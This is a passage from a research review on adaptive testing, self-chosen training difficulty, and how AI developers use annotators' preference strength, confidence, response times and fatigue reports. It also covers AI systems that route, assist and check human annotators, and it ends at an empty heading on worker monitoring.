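Higher scores on self-adapted tests could mean that the tests let anxious people show what they can do, or that the tests overstate their ability. In the first of three experiments in *Effects and Underlying Mechanisms of Self-Adapted Testing* (Rocklin, O'Donnell and Holst, 1995), anxiety influenced performance less when people chose their own questions than when the computer did. An overview, *Self-adapted testing* (Wise, Ponsoda and Olea, 2002), treats this as one of the safer conclusions from the research, whereas higher average scores appear only sometimes. A vocabulary score that depends less on nerves is probably a better measure of vocabulary. To confirm this, researchers would need to show that the scores also predict something outside the test, such as later grades, at least as well as scores from computer-chosen questions do.

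The benefit seems to require a real choice. In their second experiment, Rocklin and colleagues found that question order alone could not explain it, and concluded that people probably have to do the choosing. Wise's algebra study supports this, as students with high maths anxiety scored higher when they could choose between the two kinds of test than when the researchers assigned them one. Perhaps feeling some control over a stressful task makes it easier to cope with. Vispoel and colleagues found that people with a low opinion of their own verbal ability scored higher on the self-adapted test than on the others.

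Ease may also matter. Akhtar's meta-analysis of 11 studies found that computerised adaptive tests did not make people less anxious or more motivated overall than fixed tests did, with an average effect of 0.06 standard deviations. But in the two studies that made the adaptive test easier, so that people got more than half of the questions right, the effect was 0.22. That is only two studies, and both compared easier adaptive tests with fixed tests, not with self-adapted ones. Still, an adaptive test set to a success rate of 70 percent might bring some of the same relief, though it would need about five more questions. It would not give people control, and students in the study by Vispoel and colleagues preferred tests that gave them as much control and information as possible.

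### Choosing training tasks by effort and efficiency

In training, a choice of difficulty has to be judged by what people learn from it. Some of the closest comparisons come from simulated air traffic control. *Dynamic problem selection in air traffic control training* (Camp, Paas and colleagues, 2001) compared four ways of choosing a trainee's next problem. One followed a fixed sequence from simple to complex, and the other three based each choice on the trainee's mental effort, performance, or "mental efficiency", which combines the two. Afterwards, all the trainees tried to apply what they had learned to new problems.

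Educational psychologists usually calculate efficiency from standardised scores, which express how many standard deviations a person is above or below the group's average. With z(P) for performance and z(E) for rated effort,

efficiency = (z(P) − z(E)) / √2

A trainee who performs one standard deviation above average with effort one standard deviation below average has an efficiency of 1.41, and would get a harder problem next. A trainee who is one standard deviation above average on both has an efficiency of 0, and so does one who is one standard deviation below average on both, perhaps because they gave up. These two would get the same next problem, although the first is working hard and succeeding. The formula also compares trainees with their group, so the same performance and effort can count as efficient in a weak class and inefficient in a strong one.

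Camp and colleagues found that training was more efficient when problems were chosen dynamically than when they followed the fixed sequence. Choosing by efficiency worked no better than choosing by effort or performance alone, either for the efficiency of training or for handling new problems. The researchers suggest that choosing by performance may help people apply familiar rules automatically, while choosing by effort or efficiency may help them build more general knowledge of how the problems work. They also warn that the methods had different effects during practice, which distorted the comparison of efficiency.

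Measuring the benefit this way has a more general problem. *Mental effort and performance as determinants for the dynamic selection* (2004), which compared the same four methods, calculated training efficiency with a formula that includes mental effort. If trainees rate their own effort, anything that lowers their ratings will make the training look more efficient, whether or not they have learned more. For example, people tend to rate effort lower after good news about their results, so a method that gave trainees easier problems and more success could look more efficient. A test that scores only what trainees can do afterwards avoids this problem.

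In *Personalised Adaptive Task Selection in Air Traffic Control*, Salden, Paas and van Merriënboer (2006) compared choosing tasks by the trainee's own preference with choosing them by efficiency. They paired each method with a yoked control group, in which trainees got a sequence of tasks that the method had chosen for someone else. The paired groups therefore did the same tasks and differed only in whether the tasks were adapted to the person doing them. Personalised choice made training more efficient than the yoked sequences in some respects but not all. Choosing by efficiency did not make training more efficient than choosing by preference.

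The cube game had no control of this kind. Some players could have been given the speeds that the model had chosen for other people. If they had done just as well, that would have shown that the harder levels came from the rule and the model's lean towards "Too Easy". If they had done worse, that would have been good evidence that the model was responding to something real about each player.

*Dynamic task selection in flight management system training*, by Salden, Paas and colleagues, compared three ways of choosing tasks for trainees learning to use the onboard computers that handle a flight's route: a fixed sequence, the learners' own choice, and selection based on learners' ratings of their own performance and effort. The two adaptive methods had more positive effects during training than the fixed sequence, but the three groups did not differ in test performance or training efficiency.

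None of these studies shows that trainees choose difficulty as well as a formula does, for the same reason that the cube game does not show that harder levels have no drawbacks. But a designer who wants to take the choice away from trainees needs evidence that the replacement works better, and these comparisons do not provide it. They support adapting the tasks more strongly than they support using any particular signal to do so.

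### What choosing for oneself costs and gains

When people choose the difficulty themselves, it takes longer to measure their ability, but they are a little less anxious and their anxiety affects the result less. These are the clearest effects, and which matters more depends on the purpose. A licensing body that must decide who passes within an hour has good reason to let a computer choose the questions. A training programme that people can leave has more reason to let them choose, because someone who quits learns nothing more. Asking people also takes time and can break their concentration, which is one reason Szczepaniak and colleagues wanted to replace it.

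A designer can divide control between the person and the model. In a self-adapted test, the person chooses the questions and the answers determine the score, so choosing easy questions makes the score less precise but does not by itself lower it. The cube game could similarly use the player's ratings to set most levels, but make one level in each round, chosen at random, clearly faster than the player had asked for. The player who presses "Too Difficult" whenever the gap is under 2.2 seconds might get one minute at 1.7 seconds, which is about 70 cubes. If the player can hit nine in ten at that speed, chance will typically move the result by less than four percentage points, so a score near 90 percent would be good evidence of spare capacity and a score near 75 percent would be good evidence against it.

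Such a test would make the player uncomfortable for at most one minute, and it would measure capacity directly instead of inferring it from eye movements. It works because the game immediately detects whether each cube was a hit or a miss.

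## How AI developers use annotators' labels, confidence and reports of fatigue

A wrong label, unlike a missed cube, usually goes unnoticed. Developers therefore collect more than the label, and use some of the extra information to help decide which labels to trust.

| What annotators provide | Example | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "Answer A is better" | Trains the reward model |
| Strength | "A is much better" | Filters pairs, and sometimes changes how much a label counts in training |
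| Confidence | "I am certain" | Weights votes when several people answer the same question |
| Rejection | "Neither answer is valid" | Removes the pair from the training data |
| Time taken | 108 seconds | Quality checks and experimental training methods |
| Survey answers | "I was tired" | Quality checks after the work is finished |

Strength of preference is easy to confuse with confidence. Strength ("A is much better") is part of the label, while confidence ("I am certain") is a self-rating. An annotator can be certain that two answers are almost equally good, or suspect that one of two medical answers is dangerous without knowing which. The rating scale in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its language model, combined strength and confidence in its lowest category, "Negligibly Better / Unsure". A pair of answers in that category might need a more expert annotator or no further work.

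### Rejecting a pair

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons that Nvidia built with over 6,400 annotators. Three to five people judged each pair. They chose one of six options, from "Response 1 is much better" (−3) to "Response 2 is much better" (3), or indicated that neither response was valid, and wrote a sentence or two to justify the choice.

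If any annotator rejected both responses, the researchers dropped the pair. Otherwise they averaged the three ratings closest to one another, or dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two steps. For example, if five annotators give −2, −1, 2, 2 and 3, the three closest ratings are 2, 2 and 3, which average 2.3. The dataset then records that Response 2 is better, and the two ratings that favored Response 1 have no effect.

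These rules protect an annotator who alone notices that a pair has no good answer, but not one who alone notices a hidden error in the popular answer. They also make agreement look higher than it was. Wang and colleagues report very high agreement (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect), but they credit it partly to removing the outliers.

An option to reject can also leave fewer hard pairs in the training data if annotators use it more when a pair is hard to judge, perhaps because they are tired.

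### Strength in the training formula

Most developers reduce a rating to which answer won. Meta's engineers tried to use the strength as well, by subtracting a margin, m, from the chosen answer's lead in the Bradley-Terry penalty:

penalty = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

Here σ is the logistic function. The smaller of two tested versions set m to 1 for "significantly better", 2/3 for "better", 1/3 for "slightly better" and 0 for the lowest category. The larger version used 3, 2, 1 and 0. If the chosen answer scores one point higher than the rejected one, the penalty is 0.31 without a margin, 0.69 with a margin of 1 and 2.13 with a margin of 3. Training therefore pushes the scores further apart when annotators state a strong preference.

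The smaller margin raised the reward model's agreement with annotators only slightly, from 62.5 to 63.0 percent. The larger one helped more on clearly different answers but did worse on similar ones. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Llama 3's developers still asked annotators how strong their preferences were, but removed the margin because it helped less as the amount of data grew. They did filter out pairs with similar responses before training.

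How strongly annotators say they prefer an answer is nevertheless informative. When trained without a margin, the Llama 2 reward model agreed with annotators on 79.1 percent of the "significantly better" pairs but only 54.5 percent of those in the lowest category, barely better than chance. Perhaps the margin added little because a reward model can already detect from the answers which pairs are clear.

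*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) describes another method, which multiplies the ordinary penalty by the stated strength of the preference, from 1 to 3. Suppose an annotator calls an answer "much better" and the reward model already scores it three points higher. With a margin of 3, the penalty is still 0.69, so training keeps widening a gap that is already in the right direction. Tripling the ordinary penalty gives only 0.15. If the reward model instead scores the answer three points lower, the margin gives a penalty of 6.0 and the multiplier gives 9.1. Annotators make more mistakes on slight preferences, and the multiplier may limit the damage by giving those preferences the least weight.

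That protection depends on annotators using the scale in the same way. Wang and colleagues noticed that ratings from the vendor Scale AI clustered around "better", while ratings from another vendor, Translated, clustered near the middle of the scale. Scale AI may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgements, or the multilingual prompts that Translated handled may have been easier, so that the responses differed less. If training explains the gap, a multiplier would give Scale AI's labels about twice the weight of Translated's for the same difference in quality.

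The multipliers are also somewhat arbitrary. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses 1, 3 and 10, following an earlier project in which GPT-4o, not an annotator, judged how much better the chosen answer was. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) argues that neither margins nor multipliers come from any model of how people choose a rating. It proposes ordinal regression, which treats each rating as a range of score differences and learns the boundaries from the data. The regression might learn that annotators call an answer "slightly better" when the score difference is below 0.4 and "much better" only when it is above 2.5. Learning separate boundaries for each vendor could correct for the difference between Scale AI and Translated, provided both had rated similar pairs.

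### When confidence makes a vote worse

Giving more weight to confident people's answers can make a group less accurate. *Modelling Cognitive Bias in Crowdsourcing Systems* (Saab, Elhajj and colleagues, 2019) analysed 214,658 answers that viewers of the quiz show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?* sent through a phone app during the broadcast. With each answer, viewers marked whether they had no idea (1), were guessing (2) or were certain (3).

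Plurality voting, in which the most common answer wins, got more questions right than weighting each vote by confidence. Counting only the votes of people who were certain did worst. But confidence weighting beat plurality voting on the easier questions, where certainty is probably a better sign of knowledge.

Suppose four viewers guess the right answer and three are certain of the same wrong one. A plurality vote gives the right answer, four to three. With the confidence weights, the wrong answer wins nine to eight.

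Saab and colleagues attribute their result to the Dunning–Kruger effect. Their mathematical model assumes that people who know nothing are the most confident of all, which goes further than the evidence for that effect. Kruger and Dunning's weakest performers placed themselves only around the 68th percentile. The quiz results don't depend on the model, and may instead arise because hard questions often have a wrong answer that sounds right. The researchers also beat plurality voting by using their model to give the most confident viewers less weight than moderately confident ones.

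Whether weighting votes by confidence helps depends on who is voting. Saab and colleagues describe an experiment by Prelec and others in which people judged the prices of 90 modern artworks from reproductions. Weighting by confidence beat the majority vote among people who worked in galleries and museums, but did worse than the majority vote among MIT graduate students who had never taken an art course. An AI developer should therefore not assume that a lawyer's confidence means the same thing for legal answers as for medical ones. The developer could use gold items in each subject to check whether confident labels are right more often.

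Developers can also use self-assessments to choose annotators instead of weighting their votes. Saab and colleagues cite work by Gadiraju and others, who selected one group of online workers by test performance alone and another by both test performance and the accuracy of their self-assessments. The second group did better at judging the sentiment of texts.

In at least one kind of task, weighting annotations by confidence that software infers from behaviour has worked better than majority voting. In *Clickstream analysis for crowd-based object segmentation with confidence* (2016), people traced the outlines of objects in images, and software estimated the quality of each outline from the person's mouse actions. Weighting by these estimates took 75 percent fewer annotations, on average, than ordinary majority voting to reach the same quality. Researchers can check such estimates by comparing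 the outlines with correct ones, but they have no such check for most preference labels.

### What a quick choice might mean

Response time is an appealing signal because it is very easy to record and does not interrupt the annotator. The theory behind it is the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to explain both what people choose and how long they take. The model assumes that evidence for one option or the other builds up over time, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold and the person chooses. Evidence takes longer to reach the threshold when the two answers are close in quality than when one is much better.

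Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use this model to train reward models. If "gap" is the difference between the two answers' scores and a is the threshold, then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2a × gap))

average time = a × tanh(a × gap) / gap

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. The formula for choices is the Bradley-Terry model with a different scale. With a threshold of 1, and time in arbitrary units, the formulas give:

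| Gap | Chance of choosing the better answer | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

People almost always choose the better answer whether the gap in scores is 2 or 4, so it is hard to tell the two gaps apart from choices alone. But people respond in half the time when the gap is 4. For simple reward models, Sawarni and colleagues prove that the error from using choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the scores, while the error of their method grows much more slowly.

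With a threshold of 1, the gap equals the average choice (counting A as 1 and B as −1) divided by the average time. A developer seldom has enough labels for one pair to calculate either average, so the method has to predict the time, and a bad prediction could distort the scores. To guard against this, Sawarni and colleagues use the penalty

(Y − s × (T − t) − gap × t)²

where Y is the choice, T is the recorded time, t is the predicted average time and s is a rough first estimate of the gap. On average, this penalty is smallest at the true gap if either s or t is correct, so one can make up for errors in the other.

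Response times could also show how strongly annotators prefer one answer to another. Suppose seven in ten annotators prefer A by one point and three in ten prefer B by four. A gets about 62 percent of the choices, although the average preference favours B by half a point. The annotators who prefer B would take about a third as long to choose as the others. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that developers can use response times to recover the average preference, even if the annotators are anonymous and each makes only one choice. A developer might still have good reason to side with the majority instead of the average.

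There is little evidence that this works for real annotators. Sawarni and colleagues simulated all their response times with the same drift-diffusion model that their method assumes. Echenique and colleagues also tested their method on real choices between rewards at different times, but those options are much quicker to read than two AI answers. When annotators compare texts, much of their response time may be reading time, which depends on the texts' length and difficulty.

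A hurried annotator poses a more serious problem. In the drift-diffusion model, hurrying means lowering the threshold. Suppose a tired annotator halves it, from 1 to 0.5, on a pair with a gap of 0.5. The average time falls from 0.92 to about 0.24, and the chance of choosing the better answer falls from 73 to 62 percent. An estimate based only on time, assuming the threshold was still 1, would put the gap at about 4. Sawarni and colleagues' method also uses the choices, so its estimate would be closer, but at 1 it would still be twice the true value. The annotator's preferences would appear stronger even though the labels had become less reliable. Echenique and colleagues assume in their main results that all annotators share one threshold, and fatigue is an obvious reason that assumption could fail.

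Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, tried a more cautious method on MultiPref, a dataset that records response times. They ranked each annotator's choices from fastest to slowest instead of converting seconds into scores, so that a naturally slow reader would not seem indifferent to everything. They then trained the reward model to give larger score gaps to the faster choices. They also tried the same method with annotators' stated strength of preference ("slight" or "clear") and with the level of agreement among the four people who judged each pair.

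Response time did not help. Stated strength of preference raised accuracy on a separate test of reward models by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41). Agreement raised it by 3.0 points. Training that used agreement as the signal matched ordinary training with about 30 percent fewer pairs.

Kaufmann and colleagues think response time may have failed because MultiPref's annotators also had to rate the strength of their preference, judge several qualities and write a justification, which added to the recorded time. Response time might be a better signal in a simpler task. But developers often want those extra answers, so it may be least useful in the tasks that collect the most information. Measuring agreement instead requires a developer to pay several people to judge every pair.

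### What a fatigue survey can show

Researchers usually survey annotators about fatigue after the labeling is done, and use the answers to argue that the labels are sound. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), for example, seven undergraduates each compared 60 pairs of AI-written short stories, choosing the better story overall and on five qualities such as empathy and authenticity. On average, two annotators agreed only 54 percent of the time, when chance would give 50, so the researchers needed to know whether the annotators had different tastes or had done the work badly.

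In a survey afterwards, four of the seven annotators reported no fatigue. Of the three who did, one said fatigue would have changed their labels and two said "maybe". All seven felt confident in their ability to judge the stories, mostly rating it 4 or 5 out of 5. The annotators kept a steady pace, and removing any one of them changed the results by at most 4.1 percentage points. The researchers concluded that the disagreement mostly reflected taste.

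Other evidence supports that conclusion better than the survey does. All seven annotators agreed on a few pairs where one story was clearly better. Six annotators' overall choices also matched their choices on at least one of the five qualities fairly closely, which would not happen if they were answering at random.

The survey is weaker evidence because it relies on people knowing whether tiredness affected their judgement. In the sleep experiments, people's performance kept worsening after their sleepiness ratings had almost levelled off. The survey also came only once, at the end, so it can't show which labels were affected. The three annotators who reported fatigue made 180 of the 420 overall choices, and the one who said the fatigue would have mattered made 60.

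Completion times need interpretation too. The fastest annotator took a median of 108 seconds per pair of about 1,070 words, which means reading nearly 600 words a minute even if the six choices took no time. The researchers kept this annotator's labels because the annotator was a professional reader with a steady pace, and because leaving the labels out changed the results by less than two points. That was reasonable for this study, but someone can keep a steady pace while their attention varies. Removing one annotator at a time also can't reveal an error that all seven shared.

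A better check would be to show annotators a few of their early pairs again near the end. If they changed their minds more often than rested people do, fatigue would be a likely cause, whether or not they felt tired. The study also didn't let annotators call a pair a tie or say they were unsure, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the recorded preferences may therefore reflect indifference.

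### Whether an annotator's state can reverse a preference

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that labels from strained annotators could carry a bias that collecting more labels would not remove. A large enough bias could reverse a preference.

Suppose rested annotators prefer A 45 percent of the time, annotators under a heavy workload prefer it 70 percent of the time, and 30 percent of the labels come from the second group. A's share is then

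0.7 × 45% + 0.3 × 70% = 52.5%

Rested annotators prefer response B by 0.20 in Bradley-Terry score, but the reward model scores response A higher by 0.10. The order reverses once more than a fifth of the labels come from overloaded annotators.

Checking for agreement could make this worse. Two rested annotators would agree on this pair 50.5 percent of the time, while two overloaded ones would agree 58 percent of the time. A developer who kept the annotators with the highest agreement might therefore keep the overloaded ones. Testing the reward model on more labels from the same workforce would not reveal the problem either, because those labels would have the same bias.

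This is a hypothesis with a plan for auditing it, but the effect has not been measured and the numbers in the example are invented. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are mainly concerned with strain from distressing material and poor working conditions, so applying their argument to workload takes a further step. They predict that strained annotators will favour answers that offer immediate emotional support and unconditional validation, especially when the prompt is about grief, loneliness or crisis. Most of the evidence that data workers suffer such strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling. Annotators might carry that strain over to comparing answers, or encounter distressing prompts in the comparisons themselves.

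There is better evidence that annotators' errors can lean in one direction, whatever the cause. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found systematic, directional inconsistency in two datasets of human feedback. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of whether content was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale, so these annotators' errors did not cancel out. But removing people also changes whose opinions are left, and these figures don't link the inconsistency to fatigue or workload.

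Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a pilot to test whether their measures of emotional style are reliable, by comparing answers to 200 prompts from three training stages of one open model. The pilot would not identify the cause. That requires either records of individual annotators' work, which companies hold, or a controlled experiment. The hypothesis would look much weaker if an annotator's labels did not drift within a session, once researchers had accounted for changes in topic, instructions and the models being compared.

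A developer could run such an experiment during ordinary work by randomly assigning annotators to label the same pairs either early or late in a shift. With 100 independent labels from each group, chance would typically move the difference between the groups by about seven percentage points, so a change from 45 to 70 percent would be obvious. A five-point change would take nearly 3,000 labels from each group to show up as clearly.

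## AI systems that assign, assist and monitor annotators

An AI system can take part in annotation without giving the final label. It can choose which items a person judges, help the person judge them, or check the person's work. Researchers have measured how the first two roles affect label accuracy, but seldom how they affect workload.

### Sending people the items an AI doubts

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested routing and assistance together at Google DeepMind. The task was to decide whether a sentence from an answer by Gemini, Google's chatbot, was factually accurate. The test set had 1,918 sentences from real conversations. Three trained fact-checkers had judged each one, and their majority verdict counted as correct.

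The AI rater, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, threw out runs in the wrong format and took the most common verdict from the rest. The AI's confidence was the share of valid runs that gave that verdict. For example, if 20 of 33 valid runs ended in "accurate", the confidence was 0.61.

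They also had 475 online workers judge the sentences without help, with five or six people judging each one. The AI was more accurate than these people overall, but less accurate on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower. Giving people those sentences and leaving the rest to the AI worked better than using either alone.

| Who judged | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 that the AI doubted |
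|---|---|---|
| Majority of people | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| AI, with people judging the 280 | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| The same, with people shown evidence | 91.3% | 84.5% |

An appendix to the paper lists the human majority's accuracy as 84.7 percent instead of 80.6, which is still below the AI's. A single worker was right 75.1 percent of the time.

The improvement from 87.7 to 89.3 percent amounts to about 30 sentences. Of the 280 doubtful sentences, the AI got about 169 right and people got about 200. The researchers picked the cut-off of 0.62 because it gave one of the best results on the same sentences, so the gain on new sentences could be smaller.

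Routing of this kind leaves people with harder work. The majority of workers got 19 percent of all sentences wrong, but 29 percent of those the AI doubted. In this test, the AI's doubt about its own answers overlapped with what people found difficult, but such doubt is not an estimate of human difficulty, which language models judge poorly.

The 71.3 percent also came from people who judged the whole set, with easy sentences mixed in with the hard ones. In a working system, the AI would handle the easy sentences, about 85 percent of the set, and people would see only the rest. Later rounds came closer to this by using only the 611 sentences with the lowest confidence, in sessions of one to three hours.

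Jain and colleagues did not measure workload in any round. They recorded the time per sentence, asked how helpful the AI's information was, and collected confidence ratings on a four-point scale, but left those ratings out of the analysis. We therefore don't know how demanding people found the routed sentences. Asking them might not have told us, because people who see only hard items may come to rate them as ordinary.

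### Assigning items by fatigue

A platform could also take the annotator's state into account. *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025) presents a system that ranks the available annotators for each item by their past accuracy, mood and fatigue. With this system, annotators made fewer errors than with one that ignored mood and fatigue, and the model trained on their labels became slightly more accurate.

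But all of the annotators were simulated. Mortágua programmed fatigue to reduce their performance, by 2 percent in some runs and 4 percent in others, and gave the system their fatigue levels. A system with this information should do well when fatigue causes errors by design. A real platform would have to estimate fatigue from self-ratings, which can level off while performance keeps getting worse, or from sensors, which have errors of their own. It would also have to detect a small effect, since even the 4 percent penalty is no bigger than the typical chance error in a score on 100 gold items.

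### Which kinds of help mislead people

Jain and colleagues gave nine groups of workers different kinds of help with sentences on which the AI had low confidence, and gave a tenth group none. Some workers saw only the AI's search results. Others also saw the quotations it had selected as evidence, or combinations of its reasoning, verdict and confidence. One group saw a "debate", two full outputs supporting opposite verdicts.

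| What workers saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45 percent is a calculation from the paper's other figures.)

The researchers counted help as causing over-reliance if it made people less accurate on sentences that the AI had got wrong. This happened when workers saw the verdict with the evidence and reasoning, with or without the confidence score, and when they saw only the verdict and the confidence score. A verdict alone, or reasoning without a verdict, also lowered accuracy, but not by enough to rule out chance. The screen warned workers that the AI's information could be misleading, but this did not prevent over-reliance.

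Evidence was the only kind of help that improved accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong. A quotation from a reliable website can be useful even if the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it. The debate made no clear difference in either case, perhaps because it was twice as long as any other kind of help and people ignored it.

The benefit of evidence is less certain than it appears in the table. Its p-value was 0.023, but the researchers compared nine kinds of help with the baseline, and a strict correction for this would require a p-value below about 0.006.

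Practice could account for some of the difference between the 91.3 percent and the first round's result, as the researchers acknowledge, because the 91.3 percent came from a later round open to everyone who had taken part before. In a still later round, unassisted workers individually got 74.1 percent of the 280 sentences right, up from 67.3 percent. Combining workers' majority verdicts with the AI's gave 90.3 percent accuracy when the workers had no help and 90.5 percent when they saw evidence. The comparison is imperfect because that round had fewer ratings per sentence, but much of the apparent gain from evidence may have come from practice.

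By then the fullest kind of help, with evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence, had become harmful, lowering individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1 to 70.0 percent. A developer who chose a form of help by testing it on newcomers would have to test it again a few months later.

Paying for accuracy did not stop people from following the AI's mistakes. The researchers offered some workers double pay if they got at least 80 percent of their sentences right. Overall accuracy did not clearly improve, and the one bonus group that saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still relied on them too much. Among unassisted workers, the bonus offer did raise accuracy on the sentences the AI had got wrong, from 61.4 to 67.1 percent. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.049), but it suggests that some errors on hard items come from limited effort rather than limited capacity.

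Every kind of help also increased the average time per sentence. Help with a judgement can improve people's accuracy, but it gives them more to read, which can add to their workload.

### Whether people can tell if an AI is helping

Annotators often report that AI assistance reduces their workload. In *Can LLMs Assist Annotators in Identifying Morality Frames?* (2025), nine people classified the moral framing of social media posts about vaccination. All nine agreed that labels and explanations from a language model significantly reduced their cognitive load. Five called the task "very hard" without this help and "easy" with it.

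Those ratings may be accurate, but they do not show why the workload fell. The explanations may have made the posts easier to understand, or the annotators may have stopped working out the answers for themselves. An adaptive loop would send harder items in either case, and in the second case they would go to the people who were checking the AI least.

In a larger study, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label themes in community conversations about health and local politics. Some worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama. In the main experiment, people who saw suggestions reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task, but they failed the check questions about as often as the others did.

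Annotators also tended to accept the suggestions, which changed the mix of labels. When the researchers scored the language models against these assisted labels, the models appeared more accurate. A developer who tests an AI this way is partly comparing its answers with its own suggestions.

The suggestions did not save time. People took an average of 54 seconds per conversation excerpt without them and 66 to 91 seconds with them, although an extra question about the quality of the suggestions may explain the difference. *AnnoABSA* (2026) reports the opposite result for another task. In a small test of AI suggestions for labelling opinions in texts, the time per example fell from 34.8 to 24.2 seconds.

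### Self-assessment and reliance

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested whether people who overrate their own work ignore good advice. Its 249 participants answered each logic question alone, saw an AI's advice and could then change their answer. After six questions, they estimated how many they had got right.

Participants who overestimated their score switched to the AI's answer in 32 percent of disagreements, compared with 53 percent for those who judged their score correctly. Their final accuracy was 45 percent, compared with 61 percent for the accurate judges. He and colleagues concluded that overestimating their own performance leads people to rely too little on AI.

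Ignoring the advice could also have produced the apparent overconfidence, rather than resulting from it. The researchers made the advice correct on four questions out of six, which was better than most people managed alone. People who ignored it would therefore tend to score lower, and a lower score makes any given self-estimate more likely to be too high.

He and colleagues also tried a tutorial that showed people their mistakes. The average error in their self-estimates fell from 1.67 to 1.14 questions out of six. But accuracy fell from 73 to 55 percent among people who had underestimated themselves, and rose from 46 to 51 percent among those who had overestimated themselves. The researchers suggest that the tutorial may have made the first group feel superior to the AI. Luck would produce much the same pattern, because with only six questions, a group with unusually good results and a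 group with unusually bad ones should both move towards the average the next time.

The experiment predates language models that are good at such questions. More recent work suggests that people also overrate what they achieve with an AI's help. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarises an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues that used questions from the US law school admission test. People who used a language model scored about three points higher than a comparison group, but they overestimated their scores by about four points.

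### Developers who felt faster

The best-known evidence that people misjudge AI assistance comes from a randomised trial of programmers that METR ran in early 2025. In the trial, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI.

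The developers expected AI to shorten the tasks by 24 percent, and afterwards they estimated that it had shortened them by 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. This figure came from the times the developers had recorded for each task, so their overall impression contradicted their own records. They were still fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times.

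The developers may have made this mistake partly because the work felt easier with AI. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and 69 percent kept using the AI code editor after the trial. People judge effort partly by how long a task takes, and they may also judge time by effort, so easier work would feel quicker. But other developers noticed no difference in effort, and Becker and colleagues did not measure workload.

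The slowdown estimate is out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 18 percent for ten of the original developers and by 4 percent for 47 new ones, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because 30 to 50 percent of the developers held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

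It is less clear that people have become better at judging the gain. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent believed AI made their work three times as fast. METR doubts that gains are as large as respondents report. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of how much AI added to the value of their work. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people used AI on simple tasks more often than others predicted, and found no evidence that this saved them time or effort.

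An annotation platform should therefore not rely on annotators' reports that an AI assistant saves time or improves their work. It could switch the assistant on for a random half of the items, then compare times and accuracy on gold items. Self-ratings of workload would still be worth collecting, because they are the most direct evidence of how the work feels.

### Software that checks annotators

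Testing companies have long used software to check the people who mark essays. For the GRE, an exam for entry to graduate school, the Educational Testing Service has had each essay scored by a trained reader and then by its e-rater software. If the two scores differ by more than a set amount, another person reads the essay, and the human readers determine the final score.

Such software could also reveal fatigue. If a reader gets essays in random order and their scores, relative to the software's, are lower in the evening than in the morning, the reader has probably become stricter. The software scores the same way all day, so it provides a stable comparison. But it measures features such as grammar and vocabulary, so a reader who rewards an unusual argument may look careless.

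An AI rater could check annotators in the same way, provided that it is good at the items it checks. But if people are sent the items the AI is unsure about, it will be checking them where it is less accurate. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, each verdict was either right or wrong, so when a person and the AI disagreed, exactly one of them was right. If their errors were independent, a single worker would be right in about 30 percent of disagreements across all the sentences. On the 280 doubtful sentences, where a single worker was right 67.3 percent of the time and the AI 60.5 percent, that figure would rise to about 57 percent. A platform that sent people the AI's doubtful items and marked them down for disagreeing with it would therefore penalise more right answers than wrong ones.

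Gold items avoid this problem, but their difficulty determines what they can detect. Schroeder and colleagues chose check questions on which nearly everyone in an earlier group had agreed. These catch people who aren't reading, but they reveal little about someone who reads carefully and misjudges a hard item. In another study, He and colleagues hid instructions in their texts, such as to select answer B, and excluded 65 of 314 people for missing at least one check. They also disabled the submit button for the first 30 seconds of each question to discourage guessing.

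Other software monitors the workers instead of their labels. In July 2025, Business Insider reported that xAI had told the people who train its Grok chatbot to install Hubstaff, which can record the websites and applications someone uses. Some objected to having it on their own computers.

### The case for monitoring and the objections

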